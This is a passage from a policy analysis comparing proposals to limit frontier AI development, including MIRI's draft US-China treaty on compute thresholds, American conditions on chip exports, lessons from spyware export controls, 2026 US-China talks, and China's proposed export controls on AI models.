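In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years, though it could catch up sooner by hiring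 researchers from the halted laboratories.

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can already download, each took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid some training runs smaller than theirs. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

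To enforce the limits, members would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and check what their owners use them for. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips in those sites. To look for hidden chips, governments would use sales records, electricity data, intelligence agencies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

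A group of 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier for training. To finish in 100 days, a cheat would need about 290 chips, which would cost 9 million dollars and draw about 0.4 megawatts, including cooling. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would draw about 40 megawatts. The larger site might show up in electricity records, but the smaller one would use only about as much power as a few hundred homes. It would also need less than a thousandth of the chips that Epoch AI estimates had been smuggled into China by 2025.

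One hidden run of that size would not produce superintelligence with today's methods. But if methods kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would achieve what currently takes about 1.8 × 10²⁶. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. This research would be harder to police than chips because it can be done in a notebook, and members would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it.

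A country outside the treaty would gain more the longer the members kept to it. It might start two years behind, but the members would have stopped advancing, so it could eventually become the only country at the frontier. Members would try to prevent this by withholding chips and imposing sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they would disrupt the country's AI development, which presumably could mean sabotage or force.

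Of the three designs, this one does the most to close the foreign computing and relocation routes, since both require many chips. It deliberately leaves existing models in use. The main obstacle is political, because both governments would have to fear superintelligence more than they feared each other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the will for such a treaty does not exist yet, that the treaty would give up the American lead, and that inspections could leak secrets.

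### Conditions set by one country

A bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez shows how one country could act without a treaty. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed an AI safety law. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws that protect humanity from AI's dangers, including existential risks, and protect workers and the environment.

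The export clause would keep Nvidia from freely selling abroad the chips that American companies could no longer install. A country that refused the conditions would keep its existing chips and its freedom to develop AI, but it would get no new American chips. That would be a serious loss for Malaysia's data centres, but China would lose much less because the United States already withholds its best chips from China. The clause would therefore put the most pressure on countries far from the frontier.

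The conditions are also hard to judge fairly. Few countries have laws on existential risk from AI, so the clause could at first cut off most American allies. Some might then pass a law without appointing inspectors to enforce it, and American officials could confirm that the law existed more easily than they could check compliance. They would also face pressure to approve a friendly government or one that had just agreed to a trade deal. An international body would face less of that pressure but would take years to set up.

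Sanders's later bill with Casar, which would ban superintelligence, leaves more to future negotiators. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, mentions export controls but does not say which countries would lose chips or what they would have to do to get them back.

The table compares the effect of each design on the four routes, assuming that its members enforce it.

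| Route | Certification | Treaty led by the US and China | American conditions on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosted services | Open unless members treat services as imports | Open for existing models | Open |
| Downloaded weights | Open | Open for existing weights | Open |
| Foreign computing | Mostly closed if members withhold chips | Mostly closed | Partly closed; older and non-American chips remain |
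| Developers who move | Partly closed; uncertified countries get few new chips | Mostly closed | Partly closed; countries that refuse get no new American chips |

All three designs leave the public with whatever model weights developers have published by the time an agreement takes effect, and published models improved every few months in 2026. People can also keep improving those models afterwards. If regulators under MIRI's draft counted only the additional training, anyone could train DeepSeek's V3 on another 45 billion tokens (10²² ÷ (6 × 37 × 10⁹)) without approval. A group of 16 H100s, which the draft permits, could do that in 18 days. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation.

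### What happened to spyware vendors

The spyware trade is a test case for agreements that only some supplier countries join. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and on civilian technology with military uses. In 2013 its 41 members added spyware to the controls. Each member writes and enforces its own rules, and the arrangement does not penalize countries that stay out. Israel, home to several leading spyware companies, is not a member, though it has its own controls. The United States did not issue its main rule on hacking tools until 2021, partly because security researchers feared that the first draft would restrict their work.

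The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) argues that spyware vendors relocated when a country tightened its controls. Its evidence comes from Mythical Beasts, the think tank's own project mapping the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, which found that companies systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid export controls. After export controls restricted the Israeli vendor QuaDream, for example, it used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers.

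This is good evidence that companies used the gaps, but it does not show how much business the controls prevented. QuaDream's later history suggests that pressure can still work. Israel cut the number of countries where its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37 in 2021, according to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. In April 2023, less than a week after researchers exposed QuaDream's spyware, Calcalist reported that the company was closing. Its foreign subsidiary did not keep the company open, although its staff and knowledge could move to other vendors.

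AI companies have already found a similar gap. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but American export law did not prevent their subsidiaries from buying the services. The think tank recommends that governments check the owners, directors and resellers behind a company. The American chip rule of November does this in part, because it depends on where a data-centre customer's parent company has its headquarters.

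However, spyware is a poor comparison for frontier training. A spyware company needs a few dozen skilled people and ordinary computers, so it can reopen in another country within months, whereas a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips. Spyware is a much better comparison for companies that modify published weights or resell access to hosted models, and an agreement on chips would not cover those companies. The spyware case is also weak evidence against Trager and colleagues' plan, because that plan would penalise outsiders through trade and Wassenaar does not.

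### Where the talks stand

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements, neither of which limits what a country may build.

Even the incident channel would require both governments to make their companies report serious incidents and then to agree on which ones to pass on, according to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who questioned the Megaspeed listing, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He expected China to stay in the race because it was close enough to believe it could catch up.

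Treasury Secretary Bessent was more ambitious on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help with licensing, since regulators that use similar tests can more easily trust each other's results. But sharing tests doesn't oblige either government to block a model that fails them.

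Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That agreement concerns how armies use AI, not which systems anyone may train. The two governments had promised a session of the new dialogue by the end of November, but press accounts of Shenzhen describe only the leaders' meeting. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

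The American rule on chips in foreign data centres came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump suggested that week Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced. Under such a policy, China's access would depend on the age of the chips. Under the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez approach, it would depend on China's safety laws instead, and a government could offer access to chips in return for a limit on training.

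The American government is also hostile to international regulation in general. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose is close to what Kratsios rejected. The administration prefers direct deals, so a treaty between Washington and Beijing would suit it better, but MIRI's version would require the United States to let foreign inspectors into American data centres.

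Some American developers might gain from a much smaller deal. Anthropic, for example, would lose less of its lead under Amodei's proposed wait between models if Chinese companies waited too. The countries would still need a way to check what a laboratory does with its unreleased models, which is harder than counting chips.

### China's own limits on exports

China may reduce foreign supply without any agreement. On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the country's best models. The report, which the Straits Times ran in full as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relies on three unnamed people familiar with the talks. The discussions covered both closed and open models, including unreleased ones, but two of the people said any limits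 might apply only to future models. Officials also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under China's national security law.

Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. The Chinese government had also begun to restrict AI companies from moving abroad. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and it investigated whether Manus and other AI companies that had relocated had broken export law. A Chinese developer trying to escape a restriction at home would therefore face some of the same obstacles as an American one.

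A formal proposal followed on 16 October. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). These include the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds, such as two trillion parameters or a top-ten world ranking on measures like performance and usage. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The two accounts differ on whether the controls would cover a large model only if it had also been trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could endanger national security if leaked.

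The draft rules' parameter threshold and open-source exemption affect how much supply they would remove. Kimi K3 meets the threshold, but its weights are already public, and the draft exempts open-source technology in the public domain. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, with 700 billion parameters, is far below the threshold despite its hacking ability, although it might be covered if it ranked in the top ten. The draft would also simplify procedures for open-source exports, for example through automatic licences.

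So far China seems to be recording releases more than preventing them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, although the government has not settled the final list. Within a week, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly registered to release models openly and license them overseas. ChinaTalk thinks the government is collecting data to decide what to license. The government has a reason to be generous with approvals, since open weights have won Chinese companies users around the world.

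The draft does not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. This is almost ideal for a country trying to keep those models out, because China would control exports of the weights and the country can deal with hosted services itself. Running a covered model on servers abroad would also count as an export, so an American cloud company might need Chinese permission to host one.

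But China would be acting for its own reasons and could issue licences freely whenever it wanted foreign customers or influence. Its controls would also not slow development inside China. If Chinese companies kept their best weights in China, American start-ups would lose cheap models, and American evaluators would lose their easiest way of measuring China's progress.
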